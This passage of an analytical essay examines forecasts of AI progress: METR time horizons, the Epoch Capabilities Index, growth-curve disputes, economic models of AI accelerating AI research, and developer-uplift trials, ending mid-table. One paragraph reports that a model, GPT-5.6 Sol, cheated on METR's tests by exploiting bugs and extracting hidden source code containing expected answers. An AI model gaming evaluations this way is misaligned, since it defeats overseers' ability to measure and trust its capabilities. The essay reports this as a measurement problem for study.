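Zvi made a similar criticism in November, writing that many people's updates looked like corrections for an earlier failure to update. The AI Futures Project can reply that its models had assigned such a speed-up a probability below 4%. In that case, Zvi's criticism applies to the models, which gave too little weight to what the companies were reporting.

The August forecast is a reason for caution about agreement between methods. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated time horizons, coding uplift and revenue separately, and all three gave similar dates. They took this as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness, but within three months they moved their forecasts substantially. The three methods used different data, but the same people had chosen the parameters for all of them.

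The November forecast has the same weakness. Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which gave central dates for a superhuman AI researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. One method extended the recent trend in research taste, another extended the uplift that Anthropic employees self-reported, and a third extended Anthropic's figures on the share of its research done by AI. The earliest date came from running the existing model and keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, although that estimate had just cast doubt on the model. Most of these methods depend on what happened at one company, so if METR or Anthropic has misjudged what happened there, several of the dates will be wrong.

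## Measured trends in AI capability

Predicting next year's benchmark scores mostly means predicting how long existing trends will last. Forecasters of rapid capability gain rely mainly on two of these trends, one in METR's time horizon and the other in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model.

### From task results to a time horizon

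METR measures how long its tasks take people by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and they work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, which is less distorted by a single very slow attempt than an ordinary average is. An AI agent then attempts each task six times.

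METR next fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the agent's results. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the curve predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is where it crosses 80%. The curve is equivalent to this formula:

odds of success = (50% time horizon ÷ task length)^β

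The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives its 80% horizon as about one hour. Those two points imply a β of about 0.56. With that β, Claude Opus 4.6's predicted chance of success is 60% on a six-hour task, 40% on a 24-hour task and 24% on a 96-hour task.

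A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and the model's chance of success on each one can be much higher or lower. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so length is only part of what makes a task hard for AI.

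In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which re-estimated its results with a larger set of 228 tasks (METR, 2026). The first four rows below come from that release. The Opus 4.6 figures come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and METR added the preview of Anthropic's Mythos model in May.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
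| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | Above the reliable range |

On 3 March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised recent models' values. The correction lowered some of them by about a fifth. The January figures predate it. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

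The human completion times are uncertain too. METR measured times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on 29 November, found that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that multiplies every task's time by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

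This partly answers Witkin's objection, in *Against the METR graph*, that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of people. The bias would affect the slope only if it differed between easy and hard tasks. For example, if METR gave the hard tasks to its strongest testers, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and progress would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

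### How the ECI combines benchmarks

Epoch AI builds the ECI from existing tests, 37 of them by Todd's count. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index that works in much the same way:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

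Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The method lets researchers compare two models that were given different tests, as long as enough other models were given both.

The units are arbitrary, so a gain of ten points has no meaning outside the scale. Epoch scaled the mathematics index to match the ECI by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Naam's rule of thumb is that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so a straight line on the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. The 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 took just under 14 months, which would be four doublings, or one every three and a half months. Outside estimates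 put Mythos at about 161 in spring 2026, a figure Todd describes as on trend and probably slightly too high.

### How the forecast depends on the data

METR's January release gives three doubling times, depending on how far back the data go.

| Models included | Earlier task set | Time Horizon 1.1 | Yearly growth at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
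| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. Changing the tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. This made the trend steeper, even though no model had improved. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

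Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows how much the period used to estimate growth can matter. On 14 January, when the record was about five hours, she reasoned that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. Weeks later, METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and she concluded that she had been much too conservative. Starting from five hours, a year of growth gives 18 hours at the rate since 2019, 35 at the rate since 2023 and 86 at the rate since 2024.

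In November METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. According to the article, the doubling time in the original plot was four months, close to the rate since 2023.

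A forecaster might use these rates to estimate when AI will be able to complete a task that takes a person a working month, or about 167 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167 ÷ 16) = 3.4 doublings. Counting from May 2026, when METR published the Mythos result, AI would reach 167 hours in about March 2027 if the doubling time is 89 days, June 2027 if it is four months, and spring 2028 if it is seven months.

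The starting point is just as uncertain. Sixteen hours is a lower bound, and Todd had estimated about 40 hours for the same model from its results on other tests. METR's 80% horizon for that model was only 3.1 hours. The table gives the months needed to reach 167 hours from each starting point.

| Starting point for Mythos | Doublings | At 89 days | At 4 months | At 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
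| 16 hours at 50% success | 3.4 | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| 40 hours at 50% success | 2.1 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success | 5.8 | 17 | 23 | 40 |

The answers range from six months to more than three years, although every row is based on steady exponential growth from the same starting model. People who agree that the trend will continue can therefore still disagree about the year in which AI will be able to complete month-long tasks.

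### A single step up or continuing acceleration

Epoch AI's April 2026 study tested whether progress had sped up. It covered four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding test in which models get five attempts and no outside tools. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date.

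Flexibility alone can make a curve fit past data better. To allow for this, the researchers fitted each curve only to data up to a certain date and measured how well it predicted the next six months. They then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

On every metric except WeirdML V2, Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up, compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. The best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and one for other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted results best. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not trained their models for that test's restricted conditions, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed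 a change in pace.

If the two-line account is right, progress sped up once, around when reasoning models appeared in 2024, and has continued at a steady rate since. In an intelligence explosion, progress would keep speeding up. Epoch's results favour a single speed-up, but several curves with continuing acceleration predicted nearly as well on individual metrics, so the study could not establish a precise growth rate.

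Tests without written reasoning also point to a single change. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how well models answer when they cannot write out their reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT). Across 43 benchmarks, models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes, and this horizon had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. METR measured much faster growth when models could reason at length and use tools.

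Faster growth that has one main cause may also be temporary. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, used little computing power at first, so companies could expand it very quickly. Once it uses a large share of their computing power, they can't expand it much faster than their total computing power grows. Growth in time horizons might then return to its earlier rate, unless companies find another improvement of similar size.

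Mythos was an early test of whether progress was accelerating again. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, it looked like six months of progress in two. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance and an unusually large increase in training compute, neither of which would imply further acceleration. He also considered that models might be learning general skills for long tasks, or that AI might be speeding up Anthropic's research, either of which would imply further acceleration. He suggested watching whether Mythos reached an 80% horizon of about six hours, which would again mean six months of progress in two. METR's figure was 3.1 hours, about one doubling short. If the horizon doubles every four months, that leaves two months of progress in two months, so this result gave no sign of acceleration.

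### The dispute over superexponential growth

Growth is superexponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The horizon would then grow from 16 hours to 167 in 12 months instead of 13.5, a difference too small to detect given METR's current margins of error. But ten doublings, which would bring the horizon to about eight working years, would take 26 months instead of 40, and the horizon would be infinite by month 40.

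METR chose an exponential curve because it fit the data on models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. That comparison included few reasoning models. Epoch later found that a single exponential no longer describes the data best, but a one-time switch to a faster exponential would explain this without superexponential growth.

The argument for superexponential growth is mostly conceptual. Todd reports that many people expect it because an AI that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. A reader objected that this does not happen with people, since a junior programmer who becomes good at tasks lasting weeks is not automatically as good as a senior one at leading a project for years.

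One argument holds that growth in AI time horizons must eventually become superexponential. An AI that surpasses humans at everything should be able to do any task that humans can, however long, so its horizon would seem to be infinite, and exponential growth cannot reach infinity by a finite date. But the AI's 50% horizon could still be finite, because METR calculates horizons from how often the AI succeeds, whether or not people would do better. If people usually fail at twenty-year projects, an AI could outperform them and still succeed less than half the time.

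The objections weaken the case for expecting superexponential growth before AI takes over much of AI research. They do not address growth from AI speeding up that research, which could bend the trend upwards later even if it has been straight until then.

### Sudden surges or gradual gains

METR's fitted curves also imply how long it takes AI to go from rarely succeeding at a task to usually succeeding. With the values for Opus 4.6, going from 20% to 80% success on a task of fixed length takes 7.2 doublings of the time horizon, or about two and a half years if each doubling takes four months. Going from 10% to 90% takes nearly four years.

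MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) describes a view, based on METR's work, that models go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding in a few years. If this happened across the economy, it could take workers by surprise. The MIT group says its own research overturns this view, implying that AI's gains arrive more gradually across tasks.

Gradual gains would give workers and governments more warning, but they would not refute a forecast of rapid capability gain. If success depends only weakly on task length, AI improves slowly at any one task but at short and long tasks together. The average across the economy could also hide a surge in AI's ability to do AI research, the occupation that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

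### Weaknesses in the measurements

Benchmarks stop being informative when models reach the top of the scale. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) gives the example of MMLU, on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 later scored 86.4%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating. Leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, so someone who looked only at MMLU would conclude that progress had stopped.

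METR's test has a very wide margin of error once a model solves most of the hardest tasks, because the results no longer set an upper limit on the model's ability. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6, then about 14.5 hours, to something like eight or 20 hours.

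Cheating makes the estimates even less certain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests and, in one task, extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

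Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. Lee calculates that paying one person to complete a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. To assess Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) used five separate difficult tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. Other groups are writing harder benchmarks. In November, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of the same name that covers fields from chip design to law, and the best model scored 12%. A new benchmark like this leaves plenty of room for improvement, but it has no past scores from which to estimate a trend.

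Even a test with enough hard tasks may not represent real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer, whereas most jobs require people to work with colleagues, draw on what they already know about a project and decide what needs doing. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. Some of its November tests required judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

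Naam estimates that the 80% time horizon predicted from ECI scores is 33 times the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete at that success rate. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress if horizons double every four months. If horizons on real tasks grow as fast as horizons on the benchmark, the gap delays a forecast by only 20 months. Naam argues that they grow much more slowly, in which case the delay keeps increasing.

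OpenAI's own figures suggest faster growth at lower success rates. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the task length they could handle at roughly those rates more than doubled in seven months. Both results can be right, because agents may improve quickly at work they usually fail at while remaining unreliable on short tasks. The figures could also reflect a change in the tasks researchers give AI.

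Companies also train their models for the kinds of work that benchmarks measure. Epoch notes that its evidence of acceleration comes mostly from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. This is a strong objection to using the ECI to predict progress in law or management. It is a weaker objection to using the ECI to forecast automated AI research, which involves a lot of programming, but that research also requires choosing a direction, which is among the hardest skills to score.

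Public results also lag behind companies' internal models. METR does not test every model, and it publishes a model's horizon only after the model is public. If the doubling time and the delay are both always four months, the true record is one doubling ahead of the public one, but the trend has the same slope. If the delay grows, public data make progress look slower than it is. Zvi notes that Anthropic's public models are consistent with a one-time jump at Mythos, but that adding its unreleased models suggests continuing acceleration.

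### Why a steady exponential does not decide the question

People who forecast rapid capability gain may expect steady exponential growth until AI can do most AI research, and acceleration only after that. People who expect slower progress over decades may predict the same growth for the next two years. If they do, observing that growth would not favour either forecast.

A straight trend line can have different causes. Progress could be steady because companies keep increasing computing power and staff, with hardly any help from AI, or because AI helps more and more while new improvements become harder to find. The trend would probably slow in the first case if investment levelled off, and it could speed up in the second if AI's contribution grew faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

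Todd thinks that if present trends continue, they will probably lead to something like AGI and an intelligence explosion in three to four years, and that faster progress could shorten this to one or two. But nobody knows what time horizon is enough to automate research.

The longer a steady exponential lasted, the harder it would be to reconcile with a slow forecast. Even with a seven-month doubling time, ten more years of growth would raise the horizon from 16 hours to more than a thousand working years. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 therefore has to believe either that the trend will slow well before then, or that an AI could complete software projects of that size and still be unable to do most other professional work.

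## Economic models of AI improving AI

Past trends in capability cannot show what happens once AI takes over AI research, because this has not yet happened at any company. Economists study this question using models they first built for ordinary research, in which discoveries accumulate but new ones often become harder to find.

### The feedback loop and the number r

Let S be the level of a company's AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets from a fixed set of chips. If S doubles, the company can run twice as many equally good AI researchers on the same hardware. Let R be all the research that has gone into the software so far. An exponent, r, links the two:

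S = R^r

So r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles.

Now suppose AI does all the research and the company adds no chips. Research effort per month is then proportional to S, so each doubling of software also doubles the effort going into the next one. But the next doubling needs more research than the last, by a factor of 2^(1/r). Dividing the research needed by the effort available gives the time it takes:

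length of next doubling ÷ length of last doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

| r | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 71% | 3.3 months |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 89% | 6.3 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 100% | 10 months |
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 135% | 53 months |

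When r = 1, the work gets harder as fast as the workforce grows, and software improves at a steady exponential rate. When r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, so each doubling of software comes sooner than the last. This is an intelligence explosion, and in the model software becomes infinitely good within a finite time (3.4 months in the first row). When r is below 1, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, so software keeps improving but each doubling takes longer than the last.

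### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson (2025), writing for the research group Forethought, concluded that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which would put r above 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turned this into a numerical estimate. They started from Epoch AI's data on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers, and made five adjustments.

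| Step | r after it |
|---|---|
| Computer vision data | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning and other work after initial training adds further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments would no longer grow | 3 |
| Researchers would no longer get larger hardware, with its own easy discoveries | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

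Their final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% chance that r is above 1. Most of the adjustments are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, so a different judgement on any of them could change whether r is above 1. For example, the fourth row cuts r by a quarter to account for compute no longer growing. If experiments matter as much as researchers, and both have been growing equally fast, r should be halved instead. With that change, the remaining steps give about 0.8, and the explosion fades. Davidson and Houlden chose the smaller cut because the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and companies can't run more of those than before.

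Another method estimates r by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) did this for language models in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They took an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and assumed that research inputs also triple, which gives r = 1, exactly on the dividing line. They also list estimates of tenfold yearly progress, which would give 2.1, and of 2.5-fold yearly progress for the initial training of the largest models, which would give 0.8. Nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power went into most models since 2024, so it is hard to tell which estimate is closest.

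### When experiments run short

The simplest model leaves out the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this need for computing power one of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Most of the researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, so abundant AI researchers would not speed up progress enormously.

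The usual way to include experiments is a Cobb-Douglas function, which economists use for goods that need more than one input:

rate of software progress = labour^α × experiment compute^(1 − α)

If labour and compute matter equally, α is ½, and the rate of progress grows with the square root of labour when compute is fixed. Four times the labour then doubles the rate, and a hundred times the labour raises it tenfold.

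METR (2026) applied the same formula to a researcher's own work, with code and everything else as the two inputs. Suppose coding takes a third of someone's time, and AI lets them produce eight times as much code but helps with nothing else. Their output rises by a factor of 8^(1/3), which is 2.

An α of ½ is a convenient assumption. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews by the *AI 2027* team in which AI researchers guessed that having a tenth of the compute would slow their progress by 40%. With an α of ½, it would slow by 68%. The researchers' guess implies an α of about 0.78, in which case 2.4 times the labour would double the pace.

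The Cobb-Douglas function also assumes that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, uses a more general function that drops this assumption. It adds σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ = 1, the function is the same as Cobb-Douglas. Below 1 the two inputs are complements, like cooks and ovens, and above 1 they are substitutes. The table shows how many times faster research goes when labour increases and compute stays fixed, with the two inputs weighted equally.

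| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 5.3 | 10 | 30 |
| No limit | 2 | 16 | No limit | No limit |

The columns for 0.8 and 1 are almost the same with four times the labour, but one is nearly double the other with a hundred times the labour. Measurements of the modest help that AI has given so far are therefore weak evidence about what a vast AI workforce could do.

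Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies' mix of staff and compute changed with relative prices. Their two estimates were far apart, and Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to get bigger as models do. The method also assumes that companies buy whichever input is worth more to them. If good researchers are scarce at any salary, a company may spend heavily on chips even though another researcher would help it more.

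In an investigation at Anthropic, METR saw no sign of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But METR said it had no confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

Even if the feedback loop fades, progress may be very fast for a while. Replacing every researcher with 30 equally able AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, would speed up software progress at once, whatever the value of r. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate for that first jump is a factor of eight, with a range from 2 to 32. Progress then accelerates less than in the simplest model, because they also allow for scarce experiments and for researchers duplicating one another's work. With their median settings and r = 1.2, each doubling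 initially takes 97% as long as the last, compared with 89% in the simplest model. Most of the speed in a typical run therefore comes from the first jump. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* reports a similar calculation with r at only 0.7, in which the first year after full automation still brought 3.5 years of progress.

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that AI makes more than three years of progress within one year, and about a 20% chance that it makes more than ten. They warn against trusting the exact numbers. The greatest uncertainty is how much more efficient software can become before it reaches its limits. They estimate a gain of between a millionfold and ten-quadrillionfold.

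### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Researchers can also use such models to estimate how much AI must be helping, given an observed speed-up in AI progress. Cotra (2026) did this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the day after METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

Cotra first separated software from hardware. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, and AI had sped up only algorithmic progress. For the overall pace to double, the pace of algorithmic progress therefore has to more than double. If algorithms accounted for half of earlier progress, they must improve three times as fast, and if they accounted for two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast. Cotra used a range of two to three because she was unsure how large the speed-up was and how much of it came from AI.

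She then estimated how much extra labour that would take. Assuming labour and experiment compute are equally important, she squared the range to get a labour uplift of four to nine.

Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, while the human workforce grows at about the same rate as before, so AI's contribution has to keep increasing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guessed that after several months of this, the uplift might be about tenfold. She compares it to each researcher having ten days for every calendar day, which would help more than having ten times as many researchers, because people on large teams get in each other's way.

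The result depends heavily on the second step. With the α of 0.78 from the *AI 2027* interviews, the range would be 2.4 to 4.1 instead of 4 to 9. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) were 0.5 and the two had equal weights, algorithmic progress could at most double, so almost all of Cotra's range would be impossible. If METR's measurement is right and AI is the cause, substitution this poor is unlikely, unless compute matters less than labour.

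Cotra noted that her figure fits surprisingly well with Anthropic staff's estimate that the newest models made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered the staff's answers very weak evidence, because they were given with little effort and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the whole company's. Since Cotra's calculation is also rough, the agreement adds little confidence in either figure.

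Cotra also warned that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A tenfold uplift isn't enough to show whether it will compound, because that depends on how much more uplift the next improvement in AI will bring.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists and AI researchers, tried to answer that question. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up even with no growth in staff or computing power. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

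return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms > 1

The calculation uses a value of 1 for r, the return to research. The last number is about 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. There was almost no direct evidence for the middle number, the gain in research productivity from each additional point on the index, so the calculation instead finds how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself, which is about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the loop would sustain itself if switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

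For comparison, they used an Anthropic survey in which engineers reported a fourfold uplift. In early 2025, when the best Claude model scored 16 points lower, there was no conclusive evidence of any uplift. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, and on this estimate the loop's strength is about 0.6. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

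That conclusion could easily change:

- If algorithms become ten times as efficient each year instead of three, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and 9% is more than enough.
- The fourfold uplift is for engineers' work, which is only part of research. If labour counts for half, research effort only doubled, and the gain was 4.4% per point.
- The 9% is an average since early 2025. If most of the gain came recently, the current figure is higher.

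The autumn poll at Anthropic gives a rough check on the last of these. Reported uplift rose from about fourfold in April to twelvefold in October. If Anthropic's models improved at double the index's earlier pace of about 15 points a year, they gained about 15 points in those six months. A threefold rise over 15 points is just under 8% per point, which gives no sign that the gain per point has increased. The polls are poor evidence, but the twelvefold figure that some people quote as proof of a runaway loop falls short of this threshold.

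A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still greatly speed up progress. If staff and chips grow steadily, a loop of strength 0.5 at least doubles the rate at which algorithms improve, because each gain leads to another half as large, then one a quarter as large, and so on. METR's finding that overall progress has doubled in speed is therefore compatible with a loop strength below 1. Progress would settle at the faster rate, but would slow again if companies stopped adding staff and chips.

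A loop could also rise above 1 for a time and then weaken, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the compute needed for that process, total efficiency would only double. AI might also become far better at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without improving much at work that is harder to score. That would be an explosion in a narrow set of abilities, with much less effect on the economy.

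Their basic calculation leaves out a second, slower loop, in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips and data, and these produce better AI. This loop could push the total above 1 when the software loop alone is not enough. But investment may run out before that happens, or local opposition may stop companies from building data centres.

In a July note (METR, 2026) on an earlier version, two of the authors said the calibration was very loose and meant as a first draft. They did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

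### The AI Futures Model and its critics

The AI Futures Project combines these ideas with a forecast of when automation will happen. The group gets many of its forecast dates from a model with three stages. The first stage ends when AI can replace a company's programmers. The group extrapolates METR's time horizons to guess how much effective compute that will take.

In the second stage, AI develops research taste until it can replace the best human researchers too. How long this takes depends on how good AI's taste is when coding becomes fully automated, how quickly it improves, and how much a shortage of experiments slows the company. The third stage is the possible intelligence explosion. By then, faster coding hardly helps because experiments are the scarce input, so progress comes mainly from choosing better ones. The outcome depends on whether taste improves faster than ideas become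 harder to find. This is the same comparison that r measures, but Davidson and Houlden estimate it from past efficiency gains, while the AI Futures Project estimates it from the quality of AI's judgement.

The most damaging criticism of the model behind *AI 2027* came from its own authors, who decided that it had greatly overstated how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. Correcting this error changed their views more than any new data had. Lifland already distrusted the old model, which forecast a superhuman coder in December 2028, and had set his own median later to allow for undiscovered mistakes.

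The old model also had a mathematical weakness because it allowed time horizons to grow superexponentially. If each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite on the same date whether it starts at one minute or 16 hours. Much of the forecast then depends on the assumed curve, and far less depends on the measured level of AI than readers might expect. The AI Futures Project still prefers such a curve, but users of the new model can choose an ordinary exponential instead. The group's August 2026 forecasts from coding uplift and revenue depend less on this choice.

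Critics can also say that a model built on so many guesses gives falsely precise results. The group replies that anyone who forecasts AI makes similar guesses, and that a model with adjustable settings lets others see them and substitute their own. This defence is fair but limited, because publishing a guess makes it easier to criticise but no more likely to be right. Kokotajlo calls it the best available model of an intelligence explosion, but trusts it less on takeoff speed than on timelines.

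Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* makes a broader objection. It accepts that AI will become central to developing AI, but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential, since adding more agents and compute to a problem brings more waste and repetition. The models include some of this friction. Davidson and Houlden assume that doubling the number of parallel researchers gives only about 1.5 times the effective effort. The AI Futures Project originally left out the time needed to retrain a model before a new algorithm is useful, and adding it in August made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts. There may well be other delays that nobody has thought to include.

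Omissions can also make a model's forecast too slow. The AI Futures Project's model leaves out robots building chip factories and AI improving chip design, which is one reason Lifland thinks a takeoff lasting under three years is more likely than the model's estimate of 43%. Davidson and Houlden say their smooth curves leave out both the arrival of a radically new kind of AI and the current kind reaching its limits, and so understate the chances of very fast and very slow outcomes.

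### Checking a story and measuring the world

These models are useful for exposing inconsistencies. Someone who says that AI has doubled the overall pace of progress but made researchers only twice as productive must believe that nearly all progress comes from software and that experiments hardly matter. Anyone who is sure that an explosion will fade needs a reason to think that r is below 1, or that compute and labour substitute poorly. It isn't enough that ideas get harder to find, because they do so in every row of the first table, including the two rows where an explosion occurs.

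But modelling alone cannot determine r. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no data on spending on research done by AI. To measure how well researchers and compute substitute for each other, a company could randomly give some teams more staff and others more compute. That would be expensive, so they also suggest a much cheaper survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

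## Measuring whether AI speeds up AI research

The most convincing way to find out whether AI speeds up research would be a randomized experiment. A company could randomly choose which tasks its researchers do with AI, then compare how long tasks take with and without it. The closest published experiments come from METR, which studied programmers outside the leading AI companies.

### Two trials with programmers

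METR (2026) asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they were about to do on their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers recorded how long each task took. Randomization should have made the tasks with and without AI about equally hard, so any difference in time should come from AI.

| Trial | Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
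|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
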